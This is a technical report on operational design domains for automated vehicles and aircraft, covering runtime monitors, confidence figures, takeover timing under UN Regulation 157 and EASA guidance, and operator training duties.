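# Monitoring the operational design domain and output confidence of automated systems, and training operators to act on the alerts

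## What an operational design domain is and what should happen at its edge

The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated system is the set of conditions under which its engineers designed it to work. For a car, these include road type, weather, light, speed and place. Outside these conditions, nobody can be sure how the system will behave, so engineers add a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether the system's conditions, inputs and outputs are still reliable. When a monitor detects a problem, the system can slow the vehicle, stop it, or alert the operator, the person responsible for acting on the alert. The operator may be a driver, a pilot, a ship's officer or someone working remotely. An alert helps only if the operator notices it, understands it and responds correctly in time.

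Automated driving has the most developed vocabulary for operational design domains and their limits. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has its own definition for aircraft, and Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, propose one for farm machines, whose speed and path depend on the job (such as threshing or seeding) as well as on the ground.

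### The conditions for a motorway system

The usual definition of an ODD comes from *J3016* (2021), a vocabulary of driving automation published by the engineering society SAE International. It defines the ODD as the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a system or one of its features. These include limits on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road.

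Suppose a manufacturer has designed a motorway system for divided motorways without roadworks, at speeds up to 25 m/s (90 km/h), in daylight, on a dry or slightly wet surface with at least 150 m of visibility, and only on stretches that the system's stored map covers. Published examples are similar. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, a standards body for automation, describes a motorway system limited to four-lane divided roads in dry conditions, and contrasts it with a low-speed shuttle that follows fixed urban routes among pedestrians and cyclists.

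A feature has one ODD, however many variables it includes, and all of them must meet their criteria at the same time. A snowstorm is outside the invented system's domain, and so is a dry, sunlit, fully mapped motorway with a row of cones across one lane.

The conditions that define an ODD must be written down unambiguously. The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, provides a hierarchy of conditions for doing this. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) turns that hierarchy into a file that a computer can check. In its template, for instance, lane width has to be between 2.7 and 3.2 m. The ODD is restrictive, which means that any condition the file leaves out is outside the domain, whereas a permissive ODD would include it. If smoke from a burning field drifts across the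 road and no engineer thought to list smoke, the car has left a restrictive domain but is still within a permissive one.

A file of this sort must be integrated with real-time monitoring, and Skoglund and colleagues remark that guidance on how to do this is still limited. The difficulty is that a condition such as "at least 150 m of visibility" is easy to write down but hard to measure from a moving car.

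The edge is also less sharp than the list suggests. Strictly, an ODD exit is the moment when at least one condition stops holding, but SAE International allows some slack. In one of its examples, a system that needs clearly visible lane lines crosses a short stretch of faded paint by using a digital map, other sensors or the path of the car in front. The system calls on the driver only later, when the lines fade again for longer. This is sensible, since a system that called on the driver at every patch of worn paint would be useless. But it makes the moment of exit depend partly on how engineers tuned the software that has to detect it.

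### Who has to act

SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 are the most relevant at the edge of an ODD because they differ in who must act next.

At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, while the driver does the rest at all times, including watching the road, supervising the system and taking over immediately when necessary. The system need not keep track of its own limits. SAE International notes that engineers design Level 3 and Level 4 features to monitor and enforce their ODD, and explicitly contrasts them with Level 1 and Level 2 features. A Level 2 car may therefore continue into fog without any alert, leaving only the driver to notice that it has reached its limits.

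At Level 3 the system does all the driving inside its ODD. The person in the driver's seat does not have to supervise, but must respond to a takeover request, which is an alert to resume control (SAE International calls it a "request to intervene" and UN rules call it a "transition demand"). The definition requires the person to be receptive to alerts but not to monitor for them, much as someone can hear a fire alarm without having been monitoring it. The person must also respond to an obvious mechanical fault such as a burst tyre, which they can feel without an alert, but is not expected to respond to something as inconspicuous as the glass falling out of a side mirror.

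All of this depends on human attention, which a definition cannot guarantee. SAE International discusses a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep but is still formally the fallback.

A Level 4 system handles the edge of its domain by itself. Anyone in the driver's seat is a passenger while the system is on, and if the motorway ends while the passenger sleeps, the car has to reach a safe stop without help. It may sound an alert to suggest that the passenger resume driving, but safety does not depend on the passenger's response. A Level 3 car may manage some cases alone but depends on the person for the rest, so Felske and colleagues are wrong to write, in their summary of J3016, that systems at Levels 3 to 5 must all perform the fallback autonomously.

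The levels describe how a system is designed to work, not how it performs. Manufacturers assign them, and according to SAE International, no set of tests could conclusively verify that a level is correct. A Level 4 system being tested is still Level 4 even while a safety driver, a trained employee who supervises it from inside the vehicle, watches the road as a Level 2 driver would. The level alone is therefore not enough to determine who should have acted before a crash.

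A Level 4 vehicle with nobody at the wheel may still have people supporting it remotely. A remote assistant advises or authorises the vehicle without steering it. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops in front of an object that seems too large to drive over; the assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag, and instructs the car to proceed. A remote driver steers and brakes in real time. The British Standards Institution's vocabulary, BSI (2023), excludes driving, fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance. DGITM's *Remote intervention* (2024), a French government document, cites an EU regulation under which the "remote intervention operator" may not drive the vehicle either. The terms are still changing, and a proposal for UN guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would treat "remote intervention"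 and "remote interaction" as synonyms.

A vehicle that relies on a remote person to perform the fallback, even occasionally, is Level 3 by SAE International's definitions. That person can be late to respond or inattentive, just as a driver in the vehicle can.

### Fallback and the minimal risk condition

Fallback is what the person or the system does when automated operation cannot continue, either because something has broken or because the car is leaving its ODD. Under *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021), the international edition of J3016, a person can either keep driving manually or bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. A system that performs the fallback itself has to reach the minimal risk condition.

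A car can meet the definition of a "stable stop" by pulling onto the shoulder, switching on its hazard lamps and calling for help, or by simply halting in its lane. However, a car stopped in a motorway lane is still in danger.

Near the edge of its domain, a system can continue with reduced capability instead of stopping. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, distinguish this degraded driving from a manoeuvre whose sole purpose is to bring the car to a stop. The two can require different hardware after a fault, because a car that has to keep driving needs more of its sensors than one that only has to pull over. If the monitor detects an approaching limit early enough, the system can enter the degraded mode before normal driving becomes unsafe.

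Under the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's best practice for driverless vehicles, AVSC (2023), when circumstances exceed what the system can handle, it stops the vehicle in a minimal risk condition, and the vehicle can request guidance from a remote assistant. A slow answer mainly delays the passengers if the car has stopped somewhere safe, but it can have more serious consequences if the car is blocking a junction or a fire engine.

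At Level 3, the system keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after it asks the driver to take over, according to ISO and SAE International. If the driver still does nothing, the vehicle may brake to a halt in its lane. The standard calls this a failure mitigation strategy. Drivers behind will not see how this differs from a minimal risk condition, but the standard separates the two because the strategy belongs to the vehicle rather than the driving system and begins only once the fallback has failed.

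### Right conditions, wrong output

Whether the conditions are right is a separate question from whether a particular output is right, since a system can produce a wrong output in good conditions or a correct one in bad conditions. People often confuse the two questions because bad conditions cause bad outputs.

Suppose the invented motorway system is driving on a dry, bright afternoon, within all its limits, and its camera software classifies the pale side of an overturned trailer as sky. A monitor that checks only the ODD would not detect the error. Not every such error would formally count as a fault, either, because at Levels 1 and 2 SAE International does not class a temporary lapse as a system failure if it stems from the design's inherent limits.

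Manufacturers may also set some ODD boundaries for business reasons, such as revenue or risk management, that are unrelated to what the technology can handle. A robotaxi one street beyond its service area is outside its ODD, even though it may still classify every object correctly.

Output confidence is a number that the system attaches to an output to estimate how likely it is to be correct. It is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten outputs with a stated confidence of 90 per cent are correct. If the software labels the trailer as sky with 99 per cent confidence, a monitor that checks for low confidence will not raise an alert either. The data used to train a model set another boundary, which may not match the ODD.

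### The chain from condition to action

The University of York, in guidance on assuring autonomous systems, asks developers to show that a vehicle operates safely within its defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. The vehicle can do this by handing control back to a driver or by reaching a minimum risk condition. When a condition changes, the monitor has to detect the change, and the system then has to choose whether to carry on, slow down, stop or call the operator. If it calls, the alert has to reach the operator as a sound, a light, a message or a vibration, and the operator has to understand it and act.

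Each step leaves less time for the later ones. If the monitor misses the change, the system becomes less reliable without raising an alert. This is a silent failure, and the operator's skill at responding to alerts cannot help.

J3016 is unclear about how early the alert should come. In its table of roles, a Level 3 system issues a timely request when it determines that its limits are "about to be exceeded". In a note elsewhere, the system issues the request "in the event that" it exits its ODD, with enough time for the person to respond. Neither passage gives a number of seconds, and whether the alert comes before the exit or at it can decide the outcome.

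Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s and a bank of fog too thick for its ODD begins 200 m ahead, so the car will reach it in 8 s. One monitor examines the road ahead and needs 2 s to detect the fog. Another checks only whether the current camera image is clear. It also needs 2 s, but it cannot start until the car is in the fog. Lead time is the time between the alert and the operator's deadline for acting, which here is when the car enters the fog. If a monitor first picks up the fog at distance *d*, the car is travelling at speed *v*, and processing takes time *t*, the lead time is *d*/*v* − *t*.

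| | Monitor that looks ahead | Monitor that judges the present image |
|---|---|---|
| First picks up the fog | 200 m before it | at its edge |
| Alert | 150 m before the fog | 50 m inside the fog |
| Lead time | 6 s | −2 s |
| Where the car is if the driver acts 6 s after the alert | at the edge of the fog | 200 m inside the fog |

Both monitors take 2 s to detect the fog, but one alert comes 8 s before the other. A test that scored them only on telling foggy images from clear ones might rate them equal. Faster software would not close the gap, because even with no processing delay, the monitor that assesses the present image would give a lead time of zero.

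The 6 s would also shrink to roughly 3.6 s at 36 m/s (about 130 km/h) with the same forward-looking monitor. If the system instead braked at 2 m/s² from the moment of the alert at the original speed, the driver would have 10 s before the fog rather than 6, but the car would reach it at 5 m/s, slow enough on a motorway to risk a collision from behind.

Who uses those seconds depends on the level of automation. A Level 2 driver should already have been watching the fog, with or without an alert. A Level 4 system can use the time to slow down or find a place to stop. At Level 3, a driver who may have been reading needs the time to take over. The system is supposed to keep driving for several seconds during the handover, but if the alert comes late, it will be doing so in fog, which it was not designed to handle.

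## What regulations and standards require of monitors, alerts and training

J3016 does not specify how many seconds of warning a takeover request must give, and regulators have only partly filled that gap. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane on motorways, sets some times in seconds but requires no training for the driver. The European guidance for aviation covers more, from the monitor to the pilot's training, but leaves the numbers to the manufacturer.

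### What EASA asks the system to monitor

EASA (2024) set out its expectations in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the second issue of its concept paper on artificial intelligence. The paper lists numbered objectives for the applicant, the company seeking approval for a system. For many objectives it also gives an "anticipated means of compliance", which is EASA's early view of what would satisfy the objective. The paper is guidance rather than law, but EASA can use it in individual certification projects, so applicants have reason to follow it.

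EASA's levels differ from SAE International's. EASA's Level 1 systems assist a person, its Level 2 systems work with the person and take some decisions under human oversight, and its Level 3 is "advanced automation". Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, point out that carmakers use "ODD" for the operating conditions of the whole vehicle, which EASA calls the operational domain. EASA uses "ODD" only for the operating conditions of the component that contains the machine-learning model.

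Suppose an airliner has a landing aid in which a camera and a neural network estimate the aircraft's position relative to the runway. Visual landing guidance is one of the concept paper's use cases. A smear of de-icing fluid on the lens could produce images the network can't handle, even when the weather is well within the aircraft's limits. Under EASA's objectives, a monitor checks the component's own inputs, so it may detect the effect of the smear.

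Under Objective EXP-04, a system should be able to indicate its level of confidence in the component's output. The indication must be based on actual measurements or on a quantified uncertainty. The objective does not explicitly include calibration, although EASA calls it important elsewhere in the paper, in a passage on models that replace computationally heavy simulations. A landing aid that reported 99 per cent confidence but was right 80 per cent of the time would still be giving an indication, so the authority would have to challenge the method behind the figure.

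Under EXP-05, the system should monitor whether its inputs are within the ODD, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". Checking the range is simple, because the monitor only has to compare each value with its limits. Suppose the ODD covers distances of 0.5 to 5 km from the runway and a sun between 0 and 60 degrees above the horizon. An image taken 4 km out with the sun at 2 degrees is within both ranges. It may still be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data, if the engineers collected their distant images at midday and their low-sun images close to the runway.

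The distribution of inputs can also change without any single input being unusual. Suppose 5 per cent of the training approaches took place at dusk, and an airline's winter timetable raises the share to 40 per cent. Every image is within range and resembles some training images, but the network now often operates in conditions that were rare in its training data. EASA gives this kind of drift as an example of what the applicant should evaluate from data recorded in service. That evaluation is useful to an engineer at the end of the month, but it comes too late for a pilot two minutes from landing. "Monitoring the distribution" therefore covers two tasks, and only checking individual inputs can produce an alert in time.

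Under EXP-06, the system monitors whether its outputs are within the performance boundaries specified for the component. In flight, the true position isn't available to compare with the landing aid's estimate, so the monitor has to use an indirect check, such as a second navigation source or a rule that rejects a sideways jump of 50 m in a tenth of a second. Under EXP-07, the system monitors whether the confidence number from EXP-04 stays within a specified operational level. EASA explains in the accompanying means of compliance that outputs may not always be fully reliable, and that the confidence number should be part of the explanation given to people "as needed".

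EASA's concept paper leaves the specified level to the applicant, whose choice affects both how early pilots are alerted and how many false alerts they have to put up with. Suppose the landing aid produces 10 estimates a second over a two-minute approach, or 1,200 in all. If one good estimate in a thousand has a confidence below the specified level, the crew will see on average more than one false alert per landing. The engineers could require five low values in a row before the alert comes on. That would prevent most alerts caused by isolated dips, but it would delay the alert by about half a second, in which an aircraft flying at 70 m/s covers roughly 35 m.

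### What the system has to record

EXP-08 lists the results of all this monitoring among the data to record. Under EXP-09, the applicant should provide the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain afterwards how the system behaved and how it interacted with the person using it.

EASA intends these records to help airlines check that their crews are operating the system safely, applicants look for unexpected behaviour in service, and accident investigators reconstruct what happened. Recording should start before or when the system begins operating. For routine safety monitoring, the data should be enough to establish the nature, time and severity of each deviation and to follow long-term trends.

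The standard for accidents has stricter requirements for recording what people did. Investigators should be able to tell when communication between the system and the user broke down, which may require voice recordings or images of what someone did at a workstation. In an airborne system, the memory has to survive a crash. Without a record of both the alert and the response, nobody can tell whether a pilot acted late because the monitor failed to detect the problem or because the pilot missed the alert.

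### What the pilot must be told and taught

Two further objectives concern the end user, who may be a pilot, an air traffic controller or a maintenance engineer. Under EXP-18, the training and instructions available to the end user should include procedures for handling possible outputs of the ODD monitor and the confidence monitor. Under EXP-19, the end user should receive information about unsafe operating conditions so that they can take "appropriate corrective action in a timely manner".

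These are the right two demands, but they contain very little detail. EASA attaches no means of compliance to either of them, and gives no lead time, no threshold at which information becomes an alert, and no model procedure. A procedure for the landing aid would have to cover what the crew should do when the confidence alert comes on at different heights. At 1,000 feet they might reasonably switch to another form of guidance and continue, while at 100 feet they might have to abandon the landing. The procedure would also have to cover whether they should trust the system again if the alert lights for one second and then goes out. An instruction to "monitor the situation" would arguably meet the wording of EXP-18 without covering any of these cases.

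The wording of EXP-19 is also ambiguous. It refers to unsafe operating *conditions*, which does not obviously cover a wrong output in good conditions, as with the trailer in the motorway example. EASA places the objective under a heading that covers both kinds of monitoring, so it presumably means both, but an applicant could still argue that the wording does not require confidence alerts in the cockpit.

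The closest guidance on timing is in the neighbouring objectives on explanations. Under EXP-15, the applicant should define when an explanation will be available, given the urgency of the situation and the user's needs. EASA suggests telling the crew before the system does something that affects the flight, such as lowering the undercarriage, partly to avoid startling them. In a time-critical situation, it sees no benefit in explaining in real time, and the explanation can come afterwards. This seems sensible for alerts too, though it leaves open how a pilot with no explanation should judge whether an alert is false.

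For pilots, existing law already partly covers what the new objectives address. The certification specification for large aeroplanes, CS 25.1302, requires a flight deck whose design, procedures and training let crews manage their errors. According to EASA, the EU regulation on air traffic management does not require human factors to be built into the design of equipment, so the new objectives for controllers have no equivalent rule to build on.

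Werner and colleagues note that EASA's guidance also doesn't specify tools or methods for meeting its objectives, and they supply their own method for some of them. One step in their method, which would help with EXP-18, requires the description of how people will use the system to include scenarios in which it is outside its designed conditions, so that its fallback and limits are visible early. However, their framework addresses how to define the domain, and none of the seven objectives they select is about monitoring it.

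### From guidance to aviation rules

EASA began turning the concept paper into regulation in November 2025, when it published a draft, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, for public comment. EASA describes the draft as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers EASA's Levels 1 and 2.

Judging by EASA's description in Halldale's aviation training article *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal restates the monitoring objectives in broader terms. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records, which EXP-06, EXP-08 and EXP-09 also cover. EASA says the proposal addresses, among other problems, uncertain outcomes and how a system behaves when it meets data from outside its intended domain, which correspond to EXP-04, EXP-05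 and EXP-07. The proposal also aims for operators to understand the system's limitations and be able to intervene safely. EXP-18 and EXP-19 have the same purpose, but this wording is looser than "training should include procedures", and a company could claim to have achieved the aim with a good manual.

EASA restricts how critical an AI system may be at first, and it does not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. The ban on learning in service also makes monitoring easier, because if a model kept changing, the range of conditions in which it is reliable would keep changing too.

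The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, described a more basic worry to Halldale, which is that an AI system at the limits of its ODD may stop giving answers, or may invent one without disclosing this to the user. In this report's terms, the second case is a silent failure. EASA's EXP-05 and EXP-07 address silent failures, but their effectiveness depends on how well the monitors work.

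EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, with rules for particular parts of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that this proposal had not yet appeared, and that comments on the first had closed in March but EASA had not yet responded to them.

This delay affects training more than it affects monitors. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking, lists the regulations that EASA intends to amend, including those on aircrew, air operations and controller licensing. A training duty that binds airlines and flight schools would naturally go in those regulations. Until they include one, EXP-18 is an expectation placed on the applicant, who may write the instructions but usually does not train the crews.

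In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to systems with less human involvement, including Level 3 and operations where the end user is remote or absent. EXP-19 relies on someone who can take corrective action, so when nobody is present the system has to take it. In a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) warned that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested, but so far does not require, that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations, which is a better question than any in EXP-18.

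### The seconds in UN Regulation 157

Road standards take the same basic approach as EASA. ISO 21448 covers hazards that come from a design's limits rather than from faults. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) summarises the standard as emphasising defining the ODD, detecting when the system leaves it and triggering a safe fallback. UN Regulation 157 adds time requirements. The UN adopted it in 2020 for automated lane keeping at up to 60 km/h and later extended it to 130 km/h and to lane changes. Countries that apply it use it to approve motorway systems that SAE International would class as Level 3.

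The system has to recognise every situation in which it must return control to the driver, and the manufacturer has to declare what types of situation these are. How early the transition demand, or takeover request, must come depends on the cause:

- For a planned event, one known in advance such as the end of the permitted motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds.
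- For an unplanned event, such as bad weather, roadworks or missing lane markings, it must come when the system detects the event.
- For a failure that affects the system, it must come immediately on detection.

During the transition the system continues driving and may slow down. It must escalate the demand within 4 s, and from then on the warning must include something the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary. If the driver still does not take over, the system starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally braking in the lane at no more than about 4 m/s². The manoeuvre may not start until at least 10 s after the demand began, unless the system or the vehicle has a severe failure, in which case it can start at once.

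In the planned case, the driver gets at least 10 s to respond, and if they don't, the car still stops before the edge of its domain. A car that holds its speed *v* for 10 s and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs a distance of 10*v* + *v*²/8, which is about 200 m at 60 km/h and about 520 m at 130 km/h. At 130 km/h, the whole sequence takes 19 s.

Fog is a different matter. In the earlier example, a car at 25 m/s had a monitor that alerted the driver 150 m before a fog bank. Fog is an unplanned event, so an alert on detection satisfies the rule. If the driver does nothing and the car holds its speed, the 10 s run out when it is already 100 m inside the fog, and it comes to rest about 78 m further on. The regulation lets the car slow down in the meantime, and a sensible design would. But the 10 s are a minimum wait before the car gives up on the driver. They are not a guaranteed lead time before the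 danger, and for unplanned events the regulation sets no such lead time. (Whether 10 s is enough for a driver who has been reading is a matter for the experiments on takeover times.)

The regulation requires more than EASA does to check that someone is available to receive the alert. The system must monitor the driver using at least two signs of availability, such as eye closure, head movement or use of the controls. If it has not confirmed the driver's availability in the last 30 s, it gives a warning, and if the driver does not respond within 15 s, it issues a transition demand. The car must also record each transition demand and its cause.

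What the regulation lacks is any counterpart to EXP-04 or EXP-07. It does not require a figure for confidence in the system's outputs.

A wider UN regulation, covering automated driving systems in general, reached its final drafting stage in January 2026. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations was scheduled to vote on it in June, so anyone relying on it will need to check the outcome. Under the UN guidelines behind the draft, a system should detect when it no longer meets the conditions of its ODD and anticipate foreseeable exits. The guidelines rely more on the manufacturer's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe, than on fixed numbers of seconds. This suits a rule that must cover both a motorway car and a driverless shuttle, but it returns the decision about lead time to the manufacturer and whoever audits it.

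### Supervisors and users-in-charge

National law sets the driver's duties. Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2017, lets the driver of a highly automated car look away from the road if they stay ready to respond. The car must alert them to take over with "sufficient" time in reserve. The driver must take over without delay when the system prompts them, or when they recognise, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

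That last duty applies when the monitor fails without alerting the driver. It is awkward because a driver who is allowed to look away from the road must still notice a snowstorm that the monitor missed. A snowstorm may be obvious enough for that, but faded lane markings probably are not, and the Act leaves it to the courts to decide which conditions are.

In 2021, Germany added rules for vehicles that need no driver within an approved operating area. These vehicles must have a technical supervisor, who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes, and is therefore a remote assistant in this report's terms. The vehicle must recognise its own limits and reach a minimal risk condition by itself. It must alert the supervisor when it needs approval or deactivation, again with sufficient time in reserve, and the supervisor must then assess the proposal or switch the system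 off. When the vehicle has stopped in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers immediately. The manufacturer must offer training to the people involved in the operation, including in the supervisor's tasks.

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the person in the driving seat a new legal role, the user-in-charge. While the system is driving, this person is not liable for offences that arise from how the vehicle drives. A transition demand starts a transition period, and when the period ends, responsibility for the driving returns to the user-in-charge whether or not they have taken the wheel. To be authorised, a vehicle must give the user-in-charge enough time to prepare and take control, continue driving safely in the meantime, and deal safely with a user who fails to respond. The Act does not specify how many seconds the user must be given. Vehicles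 designed to travel without a user-in-charge need a licensed operator. Most of this awaits detailed regulations, and the government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

Under the British approach, the length of the transition period affects legal liability as well as road safety, because a period that is too short would transfer liability to someone who is not yet able to take over driving. The procedures for safety drivers in test vehicles come largely from industry guidance.

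### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limitations, detect anomalies, resist the tendency to over-rely on its output, and override or stop it. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. After a postponement described in *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (McGinley, 2026), the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI used as a safety component in regulated products. Article 14 applies only indirectly to aircraft and cars, which remain under their own legislation. That legislation must take the Act's requirements into account, and EASA is doing this through NPA 2025-07.

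### The demands compared

The table lists what each regulation or standard requires. Tests and field records are needed to show whether monitors and drivers meet those requirements.

| Text | Who must detect the problem | Who must be told | How soon | Who must have training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 (guidance) | The system, by monitoring inputs, outputs and confidence | The end user | "In a timely manner"; no figure | The end user, including procedures for monitor outputs |
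| UN Regulation 157 | The system | The driver | Planned event: early enough to stop before it. Unplanned event or failure: on detection | Nobody; the regulation approves vehicles |
| German Road Traffic Act, driver on board | The system, and the driver where the problem is obvious | The driver | With sufficient time in reserve; no figure | No special course |
| German Road Traffic Act, no driver | The vehicle, which must also stop by itself | The technical supervisor | With sufficient time in reserve; no figure | People involved in the operation, through training the manufacturer must offer |
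| British Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The vehicle | The user-in-charge | Enough time to prepare and take control; no figure | No special course for the user-in-charge |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 and related duties | The human overseer, with means that the provider builds in | The human overseer | No figure | The human overseer |

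## How a system can tell that it is outside its domain or that its output is unreliable

UN Regulation 157 and EASA's guidance both require a system to detect its own limits, but neither prescribes a method. Several research communities have developed methods, mostly in isolation, and they often use the same term for different things. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort the methods into three kinds:

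- An ODD monitor compares the operating conditions with their written limits.
- An out-of-distribution monitor compares the input with the data on which engineers trained the model.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs that the model is getting an input wrong, using either values from inside the model or the output itself.

### Why the three kinds disagree

Suppose the camera software of the hypothetical motorway system encounters the five situations below. The ODD excludes roadworks, but some of the training videos show them.

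| Situation | Inside the ODD? | Like the training data? | Software's label | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver saloon on a dry, clear motorway | Yes | Yes | Car | Yes |
| Similar saloon a minute later | Yes | Yes | Road surface | No |
| Car with zebra-striped paint | Yes | No | Car | Yes |
| Overturned trailer | Yes | No | Sky | No |
| Row of cones across one lane | No | Yes | Cones | Yes |

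A perfect ODD monitor would flag only the cones, which the software labels correctly. A perfect out-of-distribution monitor would flag the trailer, but it would also flag the zebra-striped car and miss the second saloon. Only a perfect out-of-model-scope monitor would flag just the trailer and the second saloon, the two objects the software gets wrong.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines the scope of a model *f* as the set of inputs *x* for which *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*), where Ω(*x*) is the right answer. Engineers can work out which inputs in a labelled test set are in scope, but nobody can build a monitor that does this perfectly for a car on the road, where the right answers aren't available. The car's monitor has to rely on indirect signs of an error. The scope is also specific to each model, because two networks with the same training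 data will usually make different mistakes.

Guérin and colleagues demonstrate the mismatch between unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs with small photographs of animals and vehicles. Their network classifies 93.7 per cent of the unaltered test photographs correctly, but only 80.4 per cent when they double the brightness and 37.9 per cent when they quadruple it. Yet it still classifies one of the cats correctly at the brightest setting, and it misclassifies an unaltered photograph of a frog and 127 of its 50,000 training images. There is also no obvious brightness at which the photographs become unfamiliar, so anyone who builds a test of unfamiliar images has to choose a threshold.

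They also simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, using their knowledge of which dataset each image came from. In the most clear-cut case, where the unfamiliar images belonged to none of the model's classes, the detector still typically missed more than 7 per cent of the model's errors.

That figure depends heavily on how common unfamiliar images are. Suppose a model gets 6 per cent of familiar images and every unfamiliar image wrong. If half the images are unfamiliar, the flawless detector catches about 94 per cent of the errors. If only one image in a hundred is unfamiliar, which is closer to ordinary driving, it catches about 14 per cent, because most of the errors occur on familiar images.

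Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch and treat unfamiliar input as, at best, a proxy for error. This seems right for evaluation, but it is a weaker reason to drop the other two kinds of monitor. An out-of-model-scope monitor depends on the model it checks, so whatever makes the model fail may make the monitor fail too. Also, a correct output outside the ODD does not give anyone good grounds to expect another.

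Training data can also extend beyond the ODD. Dario and colleagues found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 synthetic runway images in a public dataset were within the range of positions and angles in their landing system's ODD, and they removed the rest before training.

### Checking the conditions against their limits

An ODD monitor needs a list of measurable attributes, a unit and limits for each, and a sensor or other data source for the current value. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) gives such a list for a car that parks itself. The list divides fog into five visibility bands, from more than 1,610 m down to less than 60 m, and classes rain as heavy at 0.77 cm per hour or more. A monitor can compare a reading with numbers like these, but not with a vague condition such as "bad weather".

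This kind of monitor is the easiest to verify because it only compares values with limits. *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, by Torens, Gupta and colleagues, describes software that converts a written ODD into runtime checks. The example is a drone whose camera software looks for people on a landing pad. The ODD requires an altitude of 20 to 50 m, because people look too small from higher up and too big from lower down. It also limits speed to 10 m/s, and pitch and roll to 10 degrees either way. The software turns each limit into a trigger, a line of code that reports when the value crosses the limit.

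Connecting the triggers to real data took more work. The ODD gave altitude in metres above the ground, while the drone's log recorded it in millimetres above sea level, so someone had to convert the units and add the terrain height. In the resulting code, the lower limit of 20 m appears as 200 m.

A data-handling error could disable the monitor without anyone noticing. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, by Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, describes errors, such as a wrong unit, that make an unacceptable value appear acceptable. In its example, an aircraft is at 20,000 feet, but the software receives an altitude of 2,000 feet. The operational design domain ends at 15,000 feet, so the monitor would report no problem.

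Separate limits also assume that each attribute matters on its own. A car might cope with 130 km/h in dry weather and with heavy rain at 60 km/h, but not with heavy rain at 130 km/h. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, handle such combinations by building the ODD from recorded conditions. Each recorded condition *i* gets a bell-shaped function *α*ᵢ(*x*), which equals 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 as the current condition *x* moves away from it. The overall score is

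*α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *α*₁(*x*))(1 − *α*₂(*x*)) … (1 − *α*ₙ(*x*)),

and *x* is inside the ODD if the score reaches a threshold. The method then narrows the bells until every recorded condition that engineers have marked as outside scores below the threshold. A combination that nobody has recorded, and that isn't close to a recorded one, ends up outside.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance instead use simulated drives to refine their limits. Their algorithm learns rules such as a lower permitted speed in certain light. Engineers would have to review such rules carefully, because two of the learned rules conflict as printed. At 60 km/h in dry weather, with the same light and visibility, the car is outside its domain under one rule and inside it under the other.

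### Warning before the limit

An ODD monitor can warn before the system crosses a limit. For their drone, Torens and colleagues place warning bounds inside the altitude limits, at 25 and 45 m. In a related paper, *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) suggest setting such bounds to allow for the time a human operator needs to act.

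A fixed warning bound gives the operator less time when the drone climbs faster. A drone that climbs at 2 m/s takes 2.5 s to get from the warning at 45 m to the limit at 50 m, and one that climbs at 5 m/s takes 1 s. To give the operator of the faster drone 6 s, the warning would have to come at 20 m, the bottom of the domain.

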